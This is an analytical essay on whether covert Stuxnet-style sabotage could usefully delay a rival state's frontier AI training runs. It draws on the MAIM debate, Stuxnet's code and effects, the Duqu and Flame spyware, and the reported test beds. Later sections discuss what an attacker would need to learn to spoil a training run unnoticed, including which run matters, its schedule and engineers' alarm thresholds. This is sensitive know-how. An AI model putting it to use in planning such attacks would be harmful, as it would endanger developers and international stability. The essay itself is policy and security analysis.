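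In a comment under the article, a defender of MAIM answered that states are already fully capable of surveilling and crippling any rival project that needs a vast concentration of computing power. That may be true if the means include missiles, but it doesn't show that malware would be enough. The commenter also accepted that states would have to work to keep such projects vulnerable if AI development came to need less centralised computing.

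*Refining MAIM*, an essay by one researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that developers could plausibly notice sabotage long before a training run finished, because they track a model's performance meticulously. They could then go back to the last version they trusted. The essay concedes that they might not notice at once. The longer the interference went undetected, the more work they would lose.

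The MIRI essay also considers malware that destroys hardware, and estimates that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. That figure fits a loss of about 1,000 centrifuges out of 9,000, but the share would be about 20 percent if the total were 5,000, the lowest published figure. The essay predicts that an attack on AI chips would have similar trouble, because the chips may differ in design and belong to different organisations. Once operators noticed the damage, they could stop it from spreading with a step as simple as turning off the power.

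This is a good argument against the idea that malware could destroy most of a country's AI hardware, but a weaker one against the idea that it could disrupt a single training run. The centrifuges in one cascade could keep enriching uranium when those in another failed, but a fault in a small share of a cluster's chips can affect a whole training run. The share of machines damaged is therefore a poor measure of the harm from an attack on a cluster.

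The MIRI essay also draws on two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, in which people play out a race between the United States and China. Players commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. This slowed both sides, but the author had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. The essay acknowledges that the sample is small. The results also depend on what the organisers and players believed sabotage could do, so they are better evidence of informed opinion than of what would happen.

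These games suggest that sabotage could continue for a long time, which is hard to reconcile with Gartzke's "use and lose" or with Barnett and Scher's warning that a saboteur might run out of methods. The attackers at Natanz released several versions of Stuxnet over a few years, but for most of that time the Iranians did not know they were under attack. A leading AI developer that had read about Stuxnet would probably suspect sabotage sooner.

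The MIRI essay concludes that sabotage would probably delay a rival's project without preventing its success, and that delay alone is unlikely to deter a state that believes it is competing for world dominance. It recommends setting limits much earlier, on the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, where states could monitor one another and intervene more easily. Even if sabotage is a poor deterrent, a state that wanted only to gain time might still find a delay worthwhile.

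## The case that a temporary, hidden delay is enough

A state that wanted only to gain time would judge Stuxnet by whether the delay was useful. On that view, it hardly matters that Natanz kept enriching uranium, because the planners never expected malware to end enrichment. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, from December 2010, says the attackers failed if they wanted to destroy every centrifuge in the plant, but may have succeeded "at least for a while" if they wanted to break some of them and slow Iran down while staying hard to detect.

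### A weapon built to do limited damage

Langner calls Stuxnet a "low-yield weapon" and infers from its code that its makers limited the damage on purpose. He thinks they wanted to shorten the centrifuges' working lives and make Iran's engineers feel that their own control systems were beyond their understanding. The first version monitored the centrifuges as gas pressure rose and stopped the attack before it caused a disaster. Letting the pressure keep rising would have turned the gas solid and destroyed hundreds of centrifuges for each infected controller, but the engineers could then have found the cause fairly easily. The later version left the plant's protection system running, although the attackers already had code that could have disabled it.

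Langner also notes that in the summer of 2010 Iran had about 4,000 centrifuges running at Natanz and another 5,000 ready to replace them. He estimates that destroying every running machine at once would have delayed Iran no longer than the slow attrition did. He cites Pakistan as a precedent, since it lost 4,000 centrifuges to an earthquake in 1981 and still built a bomb. If a spectacular attack would have caused no further delay, the attackers had good reason to stay hidden.

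The code shows that its programmers avoided sudden destruction, but it is less clear what their governments wanted. According to the 2012 *New York Times* article that revealed the programme, the Americans and Israelis were aiming by 2010 at a critical area of the plant whose loss would set Iran back considerably, which sounds more ambitious than slow wear. Langner thinks the priorities changed around 2009, when the attackers began to worry less about discovery and more about finding out what such weapons could do, so his reading of Stuxnet as deliberately restrained fits the first version best. It is also difficult for outsiders to tell whether a weapon was designed to do limited damage or just didn't work very well.

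### Time for talks, and a reason for Israel to wait

The people who ran the operation described modest aims. One participant told the *Times* that the goal was to "throw a little sand in the gears" and gain some time. Obama told aides that if the operation failed, sanctions and diplomacy would have no time to work, and Israel might attack Iran and start a regional war. In *Zero Day*, Zetter also describes the purpose as slowing enrichment long enough to get Iran back into negotiations.

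American officials wanted to dissuade Israel, their partner in the operation, from bombing Iran's nuclear sites. To do so, they had to convince the Israelis that the malware was working. Several officials said the only way to do this was to involve Israel in every part of the programme.

Israel did not bomb Natanz in those years, but Stuxnet was only part of the reason. The New York Times' *Diplomacy and Sanctions, Yes. Left Unspoken on Iran?*, published in January 2016, cites the memoirs of Ehud Barak, a former Israeli defence minister, who wrote that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu nearly ordered a strike three times. He came closest in 2012, two years after the malware's discovery. Israel had other reasons to wait. Bush had refused to supply the bunker-busting bombs it needed, and Israel took years to develop a lesser capability of its own.

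Iran did eventually negotiate, and by January 2016 it had dismantled much of its nuclear infrastructure under a deal with the United States and other powers. Sanctions had by then cut its oil shipments by more than half. According to The New York Times, many of Obama's aides believed that sabotage had also played a critical part, even though Stuxnet itself had probably delayed Iran by only a year or so. David Sanger, who wrote the Times article as well as the 2012 one, conceded that it may be years before anyone knows. In WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012), he said that nobody would ever know whether Iran would otherwise have built far better centrifuges. Much of the case for Stuxnet's political success thus comes from one reporter, whose sources included people with a stake in the programme's reputation. Those people are more reliable about the programme's purpose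 than about its results.

Sanger's 2016 article also points to a conflict between two of the operation's benefits, delaying Iran's nuclear programme and putting pressure on its leaders to negotiate. While Stuxnet was secret, it could slow the programme but gave Iran no reason to negotiate. Its exposure showed Iran's leaders that the United States and Israel were deep inside the programme, which may have made them readier to bargain, but it also ended most of the delay.

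### Lewis on the alternatives

James Lewis, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, thought the critics were judging Stuxnet by the wrong standard. *In Defense of Stuxnet* (Lewis, 2012) compared it with the other ways of attacking Natanz, which were air strikes, missiles, sabotage teams or an invasion. All of them carried a greater risk of casualties, turmoil and escalation. Lewis described covert action as a middle ground between acquiescence and open war, and regretted only that the malware was discovered too early.

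Farwell and Rohozinski (2011), in *Stuxnet and the Future of Cyber War*, had made a similar comparison more cautiously. They warned that air strikes might fail, provoke attacks on American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, disrupt oil supplies from the Gulf and unite a divided Iran behind its government. But they observed that Iran had neutralised Stuxnet within months of its discovery. They argued that if a victim can repair the damage that quickly, an attacker should think hard before choosing malware over conventional force.

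Lewis argued against the fear that other countries would copy Stuxnet. He wrote that perhaps forty states already had military cyber capabilities or were acquiring them, and that Russia and China could have launched a similar attack at any time. In his view, they had not used one against American infrastructure because they feared a violent response, which was also why they did not fire missiles at it. He added that Stuxnet's code, once exposed, would not work a second time.

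His defence works only if the realistic alternative was war. That is plausible for Iran, given how close Israel came to war. Between the United States and China, the alternative to sabotaging an AI project would more likely be a negotiation, a trade restriction or nothing at all, and sabotage is more dangerous than any of those. Lewis's point about fear of retaliation also weakens the defence, because the same fear ought to stop Washington and Beijing from breaking each other's data centres. He did think states could spy with little risk of a violent response. A saboteur who spoiled a training run without breaking any equipment might hope for the same tolerance, but the victim would decide whether to tolerate it.

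### Whether small effects add up

Harknett and Smeets argue more generally that limited operations can add up to a strategic advantage, which they define as a change in the distribution of power in one side's favour. In *Cyber campaigns and strategic outcomes* (2020), they use the term "cyber campaign" for a series of coordinated operations over time that has this cumulative result. They agree with sceptics such as Gartzke that cyber operations rarely win wars or force concessions, but reject the conclusion that they achieve little. A "slow-bleed" strategy is harder to notice than one large attack, and no single operation in it is likely to bring an armed response.

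This broadly resembles the pressure on Iran, which combined several versions of Stuxnet with tampered power supplies and economic sanctions. But Harknett and Smeets mention the Natanz operation only in passing, and their main case is Chinese espionage. In one theft, Chinese hackers took almost 22 million records of current and former US government employees. Combined with stolen medical, airline and hotel records, these could reveal a good deal about American officials and their movements. The theft of data about the F-35 fighter forced Lockheed Martin to rewrite software and redesign antennas, even where China could not make full use of what it stole.

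Stolen information remains useful after the victim discovers the theft, and each new file can make the earlier ones more valuable. The effects of sabotage add up only while the attacker does new damage faster than the victim can repair it and fix the weakness that allowed it. The attackers managed this at Natanz for two or three years because Iran didn't know about the sabotage. A state trying to catch up in AI would probably make more lasting gains by stealing a rival's methods than by spoiling the rival's training runs.

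### Making engineers doubt themselves

One participant told the *Times* that the failures were supposed to make the Iranians "feel they were stupid". When a machine breaks for no visible reason, its engineers may suspect the parts, the design, one another or themselves. Checking each suspicion takes time, and the search can delay the program more than the loss of the machine does.

There is some evidence that this happened. According to the 2012 *Times* article, the Iranians responded to a few failed centrifuges by shutting down whole cascades to look for sabotage, and they fired people. People at the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, heard that the Iranians distrusted their instruments so much that they had posted staff inside the plant to report by radio what they saw. Images from the agency's cameras showed the Iranians removing centrifuges that had seemed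 to be working well.

The reports of firings come from unnamed officials, and the radio reports are based on hearsay. The camera images are harder to dismiss, but they show what the engineers did, not what they believed. If the Iranians were already searching for sabotage, they can't have been blaming only themselves. The Institute for Science and International Security, as quoted in the Iran Times, concluded that the attack "rattled the Iranians" and that they shut down many cascades for months. It also thought the shutdowns had probably limited the damage, so the Iranians may have been acting out of prudence rather than panic.

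Langner goes further and writes that the attack drove Iran's engineers crazy, but he infers this from the code's design. He notes that Pakistan succeeded at enrichment in about two years, while Iran took more than ten. Most of those ten years came before Stuxnet, so the gap reflects Iran's earlier troubles more than the malware.

Discovery may have damaged confidence in a different way. David Albright, the physicist who founded the institute, said the malware "hit their confidence", in a Washington Post report carried by CBS News. Zetter argues that once the Iranians knew about Stuxnet, they had reason to suspect sabotage behind every glitch. Both claims are plausible, but neither comes with testimony from an Iranian engineer. There is reasonably good evidence that Iran lost production while it investigated, but whether its engineers lost faith in themselves for long is mostly guesswork.

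An AI developer with a disappointing model could likewise lose weeks re-examining its data, code and chips. The most damaging outcome would be a wrong decision, such as abandoning a sound research idea because the sabotaged run made it look like a failure. That mistake could outlast the attack by years, but a developer that repeated its important experiments on other machines would have a good chance of catching it.

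### What the extra months would have to achieve

Applied to AI, the argument is that a delay of some months could give diplomats time to reach an agreement, safety researchers time to solve a problem, or the attacker time to catch up. Suppose a rival would finish a dangerous system at time *T*, sabotage delays it by *D*, and whatever the attacker is waiting for will be ready at time *N*. The delay changes the outcome only if *N* is later than *T* but no later than *T* + *D*.

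For example, suppose a rival is six months from finishing and an attack delays it by three. A safety technique that needs eight more months would now be ready in time. The delay would make no difference to a technique that needs four months, which would have been ready anyway, or to a treaty that needs two years, which would still be too late. The attacker has to estimate in advance how long the rival needs, how long the attack will delay it, and how long the safety measure will take, and the first estimate depends on information from inside a secret project. For Iran, these quantities are unclear even in hindsight. Langner thinks Iran was following a long-term strategy and was in no hurry to stockpile uranium.

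Diplomacy may be the hardest use of the time gained. The planners of the Natanz operation could expect sanctions to tighten while the centrifuges broke, and inspectors were already visiting the plant. No comparable body inspects AI, so negotiators might have to design one before they could agree on much else.

The attacker's researchers and outsiders could use the extra months for safety work, but the victim's researchers would not know they had extra time and might devote it to looking for faults in a damaged model. A developer that has fallen behind schedule also has a motive to shorten its safety testing.

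The simplest case is an attacker trying to catch up, since any month the rival loses narrows the gap. But several companies in two countries are building frontier AI, and slowing one of them helps all the others. The victim could also recover some of the lost time by restarting on better equipment. The largest AI sites are growing so quickly that the machine available after a long delay might be much faster than the one the attack disrupted.

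A temporary loss can become lasting if it uses up something scarce. The report carried by CBS News says Iran was thought to have limited supplies of certain metals it needed for centrifuges, so every wrecked machine brought it closer to a shortage it might not be able to fix with money. A country that could not freely buy advanced AI chips would be in a similar position if an attack destroyed them. Corrupting a training run would waste computing time but leave the chips intact.

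### Secrecy, hardening and a faster race

*Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) argues that the 2009 version of Stuxnet was neither very effective nor well timed, and may even have benefited Iran. According to Physics Today's summary of the argument, *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013), the malware exposed weaknesses that would otherwise have stayed hidden and may have led Iran to improve its security.

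Iran would probably have expanded its enrichment program without the attacks, because President Ahmadinejad was already talking about installing more than 50,000 centrifuges when Bush approved the operation. The Cato Institute suggests that the attacks also spurred Iran to produce more, citing the growth of its low-enriched uranium stockpile from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, but those figures don't show that the attacks caused the growth. The argument about security is stronger, because any victim that finds a security hole has an obvious reason to close it.

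Sabotage can also work against diplomacy. In April 2021 someone sabotaged Natanz again, on the day the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, visited Tel Aviv to seek support for reviving the nuclear deal, which the Trump administration had abandoned in 2018. Albright told The Intercept (2021) that he believed the attack was a signal that Israel would not support the old agreement. That month Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. In December 2023 UN inspectors found that it was still doing so, partly at Natanz, Iran International reports. The United States had once used sabotage there to make room for talks, and now Israel, its partner in that earlier sabotage, apparently wanted to obstruct them. A government that attacked an AI project to help its negotiators could likewise find its talks obstructed by an ally or by one of its own agencies.

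A developer that discovered sabotage would probably restrict access to its work, vet its staff more strictly and share less with outside researchers. These sensible precautions would also make it harder for other countries to verify an agreement on AI. The developer's government might conclude that the rival considered the project decisive, and give the project more money. Discovery would do the most harm during serious negotiations, when a few extra months would also be most useful.

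## What the attackers had to learn about the target

A government that thought a short delay was worth the risk would still need to know exactly what to attack. Outsiders can usually only guess how much the attackers in a covert operation learned beforehand, but Stuxnet's makers built a description of Natanz into the code so that it would damage only that plant. Anyone with a copy of the code can compare that description with what was public at the time.

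### The description of Natanz in the code

Engineers at an industrial plant give every valve and sensor a short label, and the files they use to program the controllers contain these labels. The first version of Stuxnet searched those files for labels that fit a particular pattern. McDonald and colleagues worked out the pattern and give the example PV-A21-8-160. This would be a valve on centrifuge 160 in cascade 8 of module A21. A module at Natanz was a block of 18 cascades. The code accepted module names from A21 to A28, with up to 18 cascades in a module and 164 centrifuges in a cascade. It also contained a table of how many centrifuges belonged in each of the 15 stages in a cascade.

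The code also matched the plant's pressure sensors. Langner inferred from the code that each cascade had 21 pressure controllers, one for each stage and six more. The additional sensors were numbered 16 to 21 in both the plant and the code. Langner thought whoever supplied the intelligence knew the plant in great detail.

The 2009 version instead attacked the frequency converters that set the speed of each centrifuge's motor. Falliere and colleagues found that it looked for at least 33 converters from two makers, Vacon in Finland and Fararo Paya in Tehran, and had a separate set of instructions for each make. It also checked that the converters were running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz. The IR-1's normal speed of 63,000 revolutions a minute is 1,050 hertz, within that range, so the attackers knew whose converters Iran had bought and roughly what frequency it ran them at.

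The code also suggests that the attackers were unsure of the exact format of the plant's labels. It accepted a hyphen, a space, an underscore or nothing between the parts of a label, and three ways of numbering the centrifuges. One used a number from 1 to 43 and a letter from A to D, which fits the plant floor, where the centrifuges stood in 43 columns of four. Perhaps the engineers at Natanz labelled things inconsistently, or the attackers had seen only some of the labels.

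The attackers had to know what kind of plant they were looking for, but Stuxnet could find the last details itself after it arrived. A controller reaches each device through an electronic address, and Stuxnet looked up those addresses in the engineers' files.

### What Iran had made public

Iran had published some of this information itself. In 2006 Gholam Reza Aqazadeh, who then ran its nuclear programme, said in a television interview that the cascades had 15 stages. According to Langner's *Applying Aqazadeh's revelations to Stuxnet forensic analysis* (2011), scientists used this and other details he gave to calculate the best way to divide the centrifuges among the stages. The International Atomic Energy Agency regularly reported how many centrifuges and cascades its inspectors had seen. Three of the eight module names in the code (A24, A26 and A28) also appeared in public.

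Pictures of the plant revealed much more. When President Ahmadinejad toured Natanz in 2008, a press photographer captured a control-room screen showing two centrifuges in a cascade out of service. Langner later went through Iranian television footage frame by frame and could read the labels on individual valves, pick out the pressure sensor for the stage where gas entered, and identify the sensors' probable maker. McDonald and colleagues illustrated their findings with a plant diagram that the Iranian channel PressTV had shown. Langner came to think that Iran was eager to show off details he had first assumed were top secret.

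But most of these pictures came too late to help the attackers write the first version. A copy was already in circulation in November 2007, months before the president's tour, and much of the footage that Langner studied dates from 2010 and 2012. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5* (2013) points out that this version was apparently active while Iran was still setting up its first module of about 2,952 centrifuges. The pictures are therefore good evidence that the code fitted the plant, but they don't explain how the attackers knew what to write. Langner suspects that the Iranians even took an idea from him. In 2011 he published a screenshot on which he had marked the boundaries between stages with red lines, and similar lines later appeared on the Iranians' own screens.

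### What must have come from inside

The best evidence that the attackers had the plant's own plans is that the code numbered the cascade's stages from the opposite end to the published calculation. The widest stage was number 5 in the calculation and number 10 in the code. The attackers could have used physics to estimate how many centrifuges a stage should have, but not to work out which end the engineers would number from. The calculation also put six centrifuges in a stage at one end of the cascade, where the code had only four.

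The controllers were a better-kept secret. Langner reports that Iran hid their details even from international inspectors, and he never spotted a Siemens controller in the footage. Yet the attackers knew which two models to attack and what each one controlled. They also knew who made the frequency converters, although they might have learned that from a supplier or a customs record.

This information must have come from someone at the plant, from a contractor or supplier, or from a computer that one of them used. Falliere and colleagues thought that an insider might have stolen the design documents or an earlier piece of malware might have copied them. Langner doubted that computer spying alone was enough, because the attackers also had to understand how the plant worked. He suggested that they had drawn on the people who had previously sabotaged Iran's programme by supplying doctored parts.

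### The reported beacon

In the 2012 interview that WGBH published, David Sanger of the *New York Times* also described how the attackers obtained at least some of the plans. He said that American and Israeli officials first sent a small program called a beacon into Natanz to map its electronic systems. The beacon sent the data it collected to the NSA and to Unit 8200, its Israeli counterpart, and the two countries used that data to design the worm.

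The story fits the code well, since such a program would find labels and device lists on an engineer's computer. But it depends on Sanger's unnamed sources, and no security company has publicly identified a recovered file as the beacon. It is also unclear how the beacon could have reported back from computers with no outside connection. An infected laptop might have carried the data out, or a person might have, possibly the engineer whom Dutch intelligence had recruited.

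### Duqu

In the two years after Stuxnet's discovery, researchers found two spying programs that shared some of its code. Both looked as though they might have done the reconnaissance.

CrySyS, a university laboratory in Budapest, recovered the Duqu malware from a European organisation and alerted Symantec on 14 October 2011. The laboratory chose the name because the malware created files whose names began with "~DQ". Symantec's *W32.Duqu*, published that November, confirmed infections in eight countries, at what appeared to be six organisations, two of them in Iran. Duqu let its operators download further tools, which recorded keystrokes, explored networks and gathered information about the infected computer. By default, it deleted itself after 30 days. Symantec thought the operators wanted information such as design documents from the makers of industrial systems, to prepare for an attack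 on someone else.

One of Duqu's components was almost identical to a component of Stuxnet. Symantec concluded that Duqu's developers had Stuxnet's source code, not just a copy of the finished malware. Programmers normally keep source code private, so this suggests that Duqu's developers had also written Stuxnet or worked closely with those who did.

But the known copies of Duqu are too recent to have supplied Stuxnet with anything. Their earliest components date from November 2010, about seven months after the last known version of Stuxnet and three years after the first. Older copies may have existed. *Stuxnet/Duqu*, a December 2011 study by the Russian security company Kaspersky, describes a component of the same family that dates from January 2008 and belonged to an unknown program. Even that component is slightly younger than the first known copy of Stuxnet. Kaspersky believed that earlier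 spying versions of Duqu had existed, but it had not found one.

### Flame

Kaspersky announced on 28 May 2012 that it had discovered Flame. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, had asked the company to look for malware that was deleting data across the Middle East, and Kaspersky came across Flame while searching. CrySyS and Iran's computer emergency team described the same program independently.

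According to Kaspersky's *The Flame*, the Flame malware was about 20 times the size of Stuxnet and could steal almost anything on a computer. It logged keystrokes, copied network traffic, took screenshots when the user opened programs of interest, recorded conversations through the microphone and looked for nearby Bluetooth devices. Its operators seemed to work in batches, infecting several dozen machines, studying the data they sent back, removing Flame from the uninteresting machines and then starting on another group. Kaspersky guessed that there were thousands of victims, including private individuals and universities, and saw no sign that the operators were targeting a particular industry.

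Later findings made it somewhat more likely that Flame's operators were interested in industrial plants. Kaspersky reported that they seemed especially interested in PDF files, Office documents and AutoCAD drawings. MITRE, an American nonprofit that catalogues attack techniques, says Flame could also collect Visio diagrams. Engineers use AutoCAD and Visio to draw plant layouts, but architects and office planners use them too, so this is only a hint.

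According to Kaspersky's *Back to Stuxnet*, the 2009 version of Stuxnet contained a module of Flame. The module, called "resource 207", helped Stuxnet spread on USB sticks. Kaspersky at first saw no major similarities between Flame and Stuxnet, but changed its mind within two weeks. It could have noticed the link sooner, because in October 2010 its automatic system had classified an early piece of Flame as Stuxnet. A researcher looked at the file, decided the system had made a silly mistake and renamed it.

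Kaspersky concluded that two separate teams had shared source code, and that Flame's platform existed by the summer of 2008. McDonald and colleagues later traced the link back to the first version of Stuxnet, which they found was partly based on Flame's platform. In Dark Reading's *'Conclusive' Link Found Between Stuxnet And Flame*, a Kaspersky researcher called Flame a "kick-starter" for the Stuxnet project. The shared code is strong evidence for that claim and shows that the programmers borrowed from each other, but it doesn't show that Flame stole the plans of Natanz.

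### What the 2012 reporting adds

Some officials said that Flame was meant to prepare for sabotage. In June 2012, Nakashima, Miller and Tate reported in the *Washington Post* (*U.S., Israel developed Flame computer virus to slow Iranian nuclear efforts*) that, according to Western officials, the United States and Israel had jointly built the virus. The officials said it was part of Olympic Games, the same classified programme as Stuxnet, and had secretly mapped and monitored Iranian networks. A former senior American intelligence official called this "preparing the battlefield for another type of covert action".

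No public evidence shows that either Flame or Duqu gathered the data in Stuxnet. The known dates rule out Duqu unless an older version existed. The officials said Flame was developed at least five years before 2012, which would have been just early enough, but the earliest use Kaspersky could confirm was in February or March 2010. The officials described Flame's general purpose and did not connect it with any particular document from Natanz. Flame may well have contributed something, especially to later versions of Stuxnet. The beacon is the only program that anyone has publicly credited with mapping the plant for Stuxnet, and nobody has produced a copy.

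The report also quotes Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, as saying that getting into a network, learning how it works and taking information out unnoticed is far harder than breaking in and causing damage. Nakashima and colleagues note that he would not discuss any operation from his time in office. If he is right, the reconnaissance at Natanz may have been harder than the sabotage, and anyone repeating the sabotage elsewhere would have to work out how much of the reconnaissance they could skip.

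### What is public about an AI project

A spy studying an AI developer in 2026 would start with far more public information than Iran released about Natanz. Nvidia publishes programming manuals for its chips and descriptions of how they work, but not their detailed circuit layouts. Many developers build their models with PyTorch or JAX, frameworks whose code is public. Satellite images and building permits show where the largest data centres are, how they are cooled and roughly how much power they can use.

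Some AI developers publish details of how they train their models. In 2024 Meta described how it trained its Llama 3 models, including how it divided the work among about 16,000 chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek has described its training methods in detail and released some of the software behind them. The Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit, publishes the training code, data and logs of its OLMo models. Job advertisements are another source. Langner noted that a power plant's advertisements can reveal which control system it uses, and AI companies likewise advertise for engineers who know particular chips and frameworks.

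The attacker's own experience might help even more than these publications. American engineers had no reason to run IR-1 centrifuges before they planned to sabotage them. But the United States and China both have companies that train large models, and either government could ask their engineers what a rival's system probably looks like. Engineers also move between companies and take their general knowledge with them.

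### What remains secret

Public sources seldom reveal which training run matters. At Natanz, every cascade did much the same work, so an attacker could slow the plant by damaging any of them. The jobs that share an AI data centre, from the next leading model to a small experiment, all look the same from a satellite. A saboteur who chose the wrong job might ruin an experiment that the developer was about to abandon.

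Leading companies also don't publish the training code they add to frameworks like PyTorch. Knowing the open-source part is a little like knowing that Natanz used Siemens controllers. It narrows the search, but the Stuxnet attackers also had to know what each controller was connected to.

An attack is worth most at a particular time, so a saboteur would want to know when a training run started, how long it should take and whether the developer was preparing another. A run may be over in a few months, whereas the Natanz plant was supposed to operate for years, so missing a month mattered less to its attackers.

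For covert sabotage, the most valuable secret may be what would make the developer suspicious. Engineers watch many measurements during a training run, setting alarm thresholds for some in advance and relying on judgement for others. An attacker who didn't know those limits could not tell how much damage would go unnoticed. At Natanz, the attackers could work out some of the limits from the physics of the centrifuge, but engineers have no comparable theory for predicting how well a new model should perform halfway through training.

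All this information also goes out of date much faster than it did at Natanz. Langner explains that Iran could not change the shape of a cascade without major work on the pipes, and it kept the same layout until 2012. Even at Natanz, he thought, changing the number of stages or centrifuges would have made the first version of Stuxnet useless. AI developers revise their software constantly, sometimes in the middle of a run, and replace their chips every few years.

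An attacker who only wanted to cut the power to a data centre could ignore most of this and rely on knowing the site's location and main equipment, which are often public. An overt attack on the building would therefore probably require less intelligence gathering than the attack on Natanz did, but hidden sabotage might not.

### What thieves have taken from AI companies

Thefts have already exposed some of what AI companies try to keep secret. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files in 2022 and 2023 while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together as a supercomputer. Having those files is roughly like knowing how the controllers in a centrifuge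 cascade fit together, although Google has since introduced newer chips.

The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, and executives believed the hacker was a private individual. Still, staff are likely to mention on an internal forum which projects matter and when they are due.

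Neither theft is known to have revealed the schedule or alarm settings of a run still in progress. That is only weak reassurance, because a successful spy would keep such a discovery secret. The public didn't hear about the beacon at Natanz until 2012, years after it was reportedly used.

### How to tell whether the burden is lighter

A developer could test how much an attacker could learn about its work by giving an outside team the public record and the sort of files that Ding took. It would ask the team which of its current runs was most important, when that run would finish, and what kind of trouble would make the engineers stop it. If the team answered correctly, it would show that an attacker could learn more about an AI project from old files and public sources than anyone could have learned about Natanz that way.

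The developer could then see how long the answers stayed correct. One good theft might be enough if they stayed correct for the length of a run, but if they were wrong within weeks, an attacker would need a source who could keep reporting from inside the company, which is harder to arrange and easier to lose. Evidence from real break-ins would be better, but companies rarely publish detailed accounts of what the intruders read.

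## Rehearsal on replica centrifuges, and the cost of the operation

Stuxnet's makers could learn the layout of Natanz from good intelligence, but they needed a test bed, a working copy of the target, to find out what their code would do to a spinning rotor. Journalists have reported tests in both the United States and Israel. Neither government has confirmed them, and the reports disagree about the dates.

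### Centrifuges from Libya

The United States got its first test machines by luck, when Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in late 2003 and handed over the centrifuges it had bought from A. Q. Khan's smuggling network. They were P-1s, the Pakistani version of a stolen European design, and Iran's IR-1 is essentially the same machine. The Americans stored them at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. *Israel Tests on Worm Called Crucial in Iran Nuclear Delay* (Broad, Markoff and Sanger, 2011) reports that by early 2004 a group of experts assembled by the CIA was calling for a secret plant where scientists could set up the P-1s and look for weaknesses. The article's source for the meeting is an unnamed participant. If the date is right, the idea of a test bed predates the earliest dated trace of Stuxnet by well over a year.

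Oak Ridge sent some of its P-1 centrifuges to Britain for joint testing, but the trials "failed hopelessly", one expert told Broad and colleagues, because the machines were too crude and temperamental to spin properly. The expert is anonymous too, but the story fits Iran's own long trouble with the design.

### The American tests

David Sanger's *New York Times* article of June 2012, which D'Ascanio excerpts, gives the most detail. The officials running the operation borrowed some of the Libyan machines for what they called "destructive testing", and the United States also began building replicas. They spread the work over several national laboratories so that even trusted nuclear workers would not guess its purpose. After several false starts, the code got into the control computers, stayed inactive for days or weeks, and then changed the centrifuges' speed so abruptly that they broke apart.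 Someone laid out the rubble of one centrifuge on the conference table in the White House Situation Room. All of this comes from participants who spoke anonymously.

The size of the test bed is uncertain. Sanger's article describes the first tests as small-scale. WGBH's write-up of the interview with him says that officials built a full-scale replica of Natanz, but its quotes from Sanger mention only a "mockup". The article's description is more believable, because a copy of a plant with thousands of centrifuges would have been hard to build and even harder to conceal.

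The accounts also conflict on dates, which is a bigger problem. Kim Zetter writes in Zero Day that a test in early 2006 persuaded Bush to authorise the operation, but she names no source for the test. In Sanger's version, Bush approved the effort before the spying began, and the rubble reached the Situation Room "toward the end of Mr. Bush's term", which suggests 2008.

There may have been two tests. The one Sanger describes changed rotor speed, so it may have been a rehearsal for the 2009 version rather than for the earlier pressure attack. But Sanger also says the worm was declared ready for the real plant only after the rubble appeared, which doesn't fit this explanation well. The 2006 test is plausible, but the only evidence for it is one statement with no named source.

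### Dimona

Israel reportedly tested Stuxnet at Dimona, the desert complex at the centre of its undeclared nuclear weapons programme. Broad and colleagues cite unnamed intelligence and military experts who said Israel had centrifuges there that were nearly identical to Iran's. One of them, an American, said the worm worked because the Israelis had tried it out.

Avner Cohen, who has written a book on the Israeli bomb, said on the record that centrifuges had long been an important part of the Dimona complex and that, according to his sources, Israel had mastered the P-1 with great difficulty. He also said he had no specific knowledge of Israel's connection with Stuxnet. The evidence that Dimona had centrifuges is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that anyone tested Stuxnet on them comes only from anonymous sources. The article places the tests in the two years before January 2011, which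 would be too late for the first version of Stuxnet but about right for the later ones.

The same article also points to the Idaho National Laboratory, which began working with Siemens in early 2008 to study weaknesses in one of the company's control systems. That July they presented 62 pages of findings at a conference in Chicago. This is the best documented of all the reported work, but it was openly a security study. Siemens called it routine, and the laboratory would not comment on its classified missions. Nobody has shown that the results reached Stuxnet's programmers, who had already finished a first version by then.

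### Why the centrifuges had to contain gas

None of these accounts specifies whether the test centrifuges contained uranium gas. Langner inferred from the code that the attackers needed a gas-filled cascade, because both of Stuxnet's attacks would affect empty centrifuges completely differently.

The pressure attack depends on gas, since an empty centrifuge has no gas pressure to raise. The attackers also had to know when to stop raising the pressure. At room temperature the gas turns solid at about 100 millibars, roughly a tenth of normal air pressure, and it strains the rotor well before that. Gas also matters to the speed attack, because it presses outward on the rotor wall with a force that depends on its pressure and the speed of rotation. An empty rotor might therefore survive a speed that would break a full one.

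The code alone was not enough to answer some of these questions. The 2009 version raised the rotors' speed for 15 minutes at a time. The Institute for Science and International Security, in the report that D'Ascanio reprints, could not tell whether the motors would reach the speed set in the code within that time, which anyone with a working centrifuge could have tested in an afternoon.

Langner's argument is an inference, but it is persuasive for the pressure attack, which disturbed the flow of gas through a whole cascade in a way that a few borrowed machines could not have reproduced. Dimona is the most likely of the reported sites to have had a gas-filled cascade, but the reported tests there came too late for the pressure attack. A rehearsal of that attack therefore has the least public evidence, even though it seems the most necessary.

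Even a good rehearsal would have left a lot unknown. Langner thought the pressure attack was so over-engineered that a small oversight could have made it useless, and that the attackers may have changed their approach in 2009 because the pressure attack had achieved nothing. They learned some things only by attacking Natanz. According to Sanger's sources, intercepted communications showed that the Iranians were mystified by the early failures. Obama later received updates every few weeks and approved each step, so every attack could serve as a test for the next.

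### From a few programmers to two billion dollars

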